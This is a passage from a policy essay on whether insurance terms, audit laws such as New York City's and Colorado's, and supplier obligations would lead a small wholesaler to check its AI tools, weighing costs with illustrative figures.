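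These exclusions would have little effect on the wholesaler's cover for its current tools. A general liability policy doesn't normally cover a payment to a fraudster, a tax penalty or surplus stock, because the firm itself suffers the loss. The exclusions would matter more if the firm's website chatbot gave a customer dangerous advice about storing a cleaning product.

Crime insurance is more relevant. Some policies cover payments that a fraudster tricks staff into making, often up to a low limit and only if staff confirmed any new bank details through a separate channel. For the wholesaler, this would mean the phone calls that cost about $33 a month. The condition makes an effective check more valuable, because a firm that skips it could lose its cover as well as the money. But the insurer may not find out whether anyone made the calls until after a loss. If an AI agent released the payment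 on its own, the insurer might not pay, because no employee was deceived. The owner would need to ask the insurer about this before letting the agent release payments.

A few insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has offered it since 2018, and the Canadian company Armilla began selling policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025. Both assess an AI system before covering it, and the policy can pay if the system performs below an agreed level. This is the closest insurance comes to model validation at banks, because someone outside the firm examines the system and has money at stake.

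Insurance is also hard to offer at the wholesaler's scale. With the invented figures used earlier, including the 1% monthly chance of a $20,000 fraud, the invoice tool's expected losses are at most $7,800 a year. If an independent assessment cost $5,000, the insurer would need to charge at least $12,800 in the first year to cover both, before any profit. Assessing the accounting software once and offering cover to all the supplier's customers would make more sense.

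Legal scholars disagree about how much insurers improve their customers' behaviour. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in 2012 that insurers can do some of a regulator's work, since they collect data on losses and can charge careful customers less. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that insurers often do little to reduce risk, partly because prevention is expensive and a customer who has become safer can switch to a competing insurer. No study seems to have measured whether AI exclusions or AI insurance make small firms test their tools. For now, the phone call to confirm bank details is probably the best example of a condition set by an insurer that would make the wholesaler safer.

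### Whether legal duties change what firms do

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that rely heavily on an automated tool to screen candidates to have an independent auditor check it for bias every year and to publish a summary of the results. In a study published in 2024, students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices to applicants that the law also requires.

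The missing reports don't prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may not use such tools, and the law lets each employer judge whether a person is involved enough in the decision for the tool to fall outside the rules. An outsider therefore can't easily distinguish a firm with no duty from one that ignores it. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the comptroller's own auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. A duty may change very little when firms decide for themselves whether it applies and face little inspection.

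Firms can also produce the required paperwork without improving the work behind it. An article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, advises mid-sized companies on the EU's deployer duties. It warns that an organisation chart "is not an oversight control" and that a company needs records of who reviewed the system and what they did when it behaved abnormally. It adds that most of these companies have record-keeping policies but often can't show that the policies cover the relevant AI systems.

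### Should small firms have bank-style duties?

The public dispute is mostly about decisions that affect people. In October 2026 Colorado held a hearing on draft rules for its new law. The privacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay urged the state to strengthen the rules. The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, wanted them narrower. Writing for the Chamber, Crenshaw (2026) argues in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that parts of the draft go beyond the law and that the state has not calculated what they would cost. He asks the state to allow at least twelve months to comply after the final rules come out, and to distinguish isolated errors from systemic failures that a firm leaves uncorrected.

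The attorney general's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adjust. Crenshaw objects that this promise doesn't bind the office and gives firms nothing definite to plan around. That objection is reasonable, especially for a firm without a lawyer.

The case for imposing duties on small firms depends on who bears the loss. Suppose the wholesaler's hiring tool rejects three good drivers out of 40 applicants, and the firm hires another good driver. The three applicants have lost a chance at a job and don't know why, but the owner has lost nothing and so has no reason to look for the mistake. The firm's self-interest will not protect these applicants.

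Bookkeeping errors can harm outsiders too. In the earlier example, checking all 900 invoices costs the wholesaler $600 a month and saves it at most $450. Suppose the same errors also cost suppliers $250 a month in late payments and time spent on corrections. A perfect check would then save $700 in total, $100 more than it costs, but the owner would still lose $150 a month by doing it. A legal duty to check could correct this, but only if the inspector knew these amounts, which differ from firm to firm. More simply, suppliers can complain, charge interest or stop selling to the firm.

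The main argument against such duties is that much of the cost is the same whatever the firm's size. If learning the rules and keeping the records takes 60 hours a year at $40 an hour, the cost is $2,400. That is 0.04% of the wholesaler's sales, but 0.48% for a shop with sales of $500,000. An owner might give up a useful tool to avoid the paperwork, or keep using it and fill in the forms without checking anything. EU lawmakers cited the burden on smaller enterprises when they softened the literacy duty. There is little direct evidence on how much duties of this kind slow adoption.

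It therefore seems reasonable to require controls where a small firm uses AI to make decisions about people. A full bank-style programme for the firm's own forecasts seems much harder to justify, because the owner bears most of the loss if the wholesaler orders too much stock.

Some duties could also go to suppliers, who know how the tool works and decide when to change it. A supplier's test can also serve many customers. If 5,000 firms each spent $200 testing the same accounting program, together they would spend $1 million. The supplier could spend $100,000 on a larger test and recover the cost by charging each firm $20, though each firm would still have to test its own unusual invoices.

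Colorado's new law already requires suppliers to give deployers a description of a tool's known limits and instructions for monitoring it. Suppliers must also notify deployers within a reasonable time of updates likely to affect the results materially, including changes to default settings. A small firm rarely gets such a promise in a standard contract. But the duty covers only tools that suppliers market or configure for decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. The law therefore wouldn't require the supplier of the wholesaler's accounting software to tell anyone about a change in how it codes invoices.
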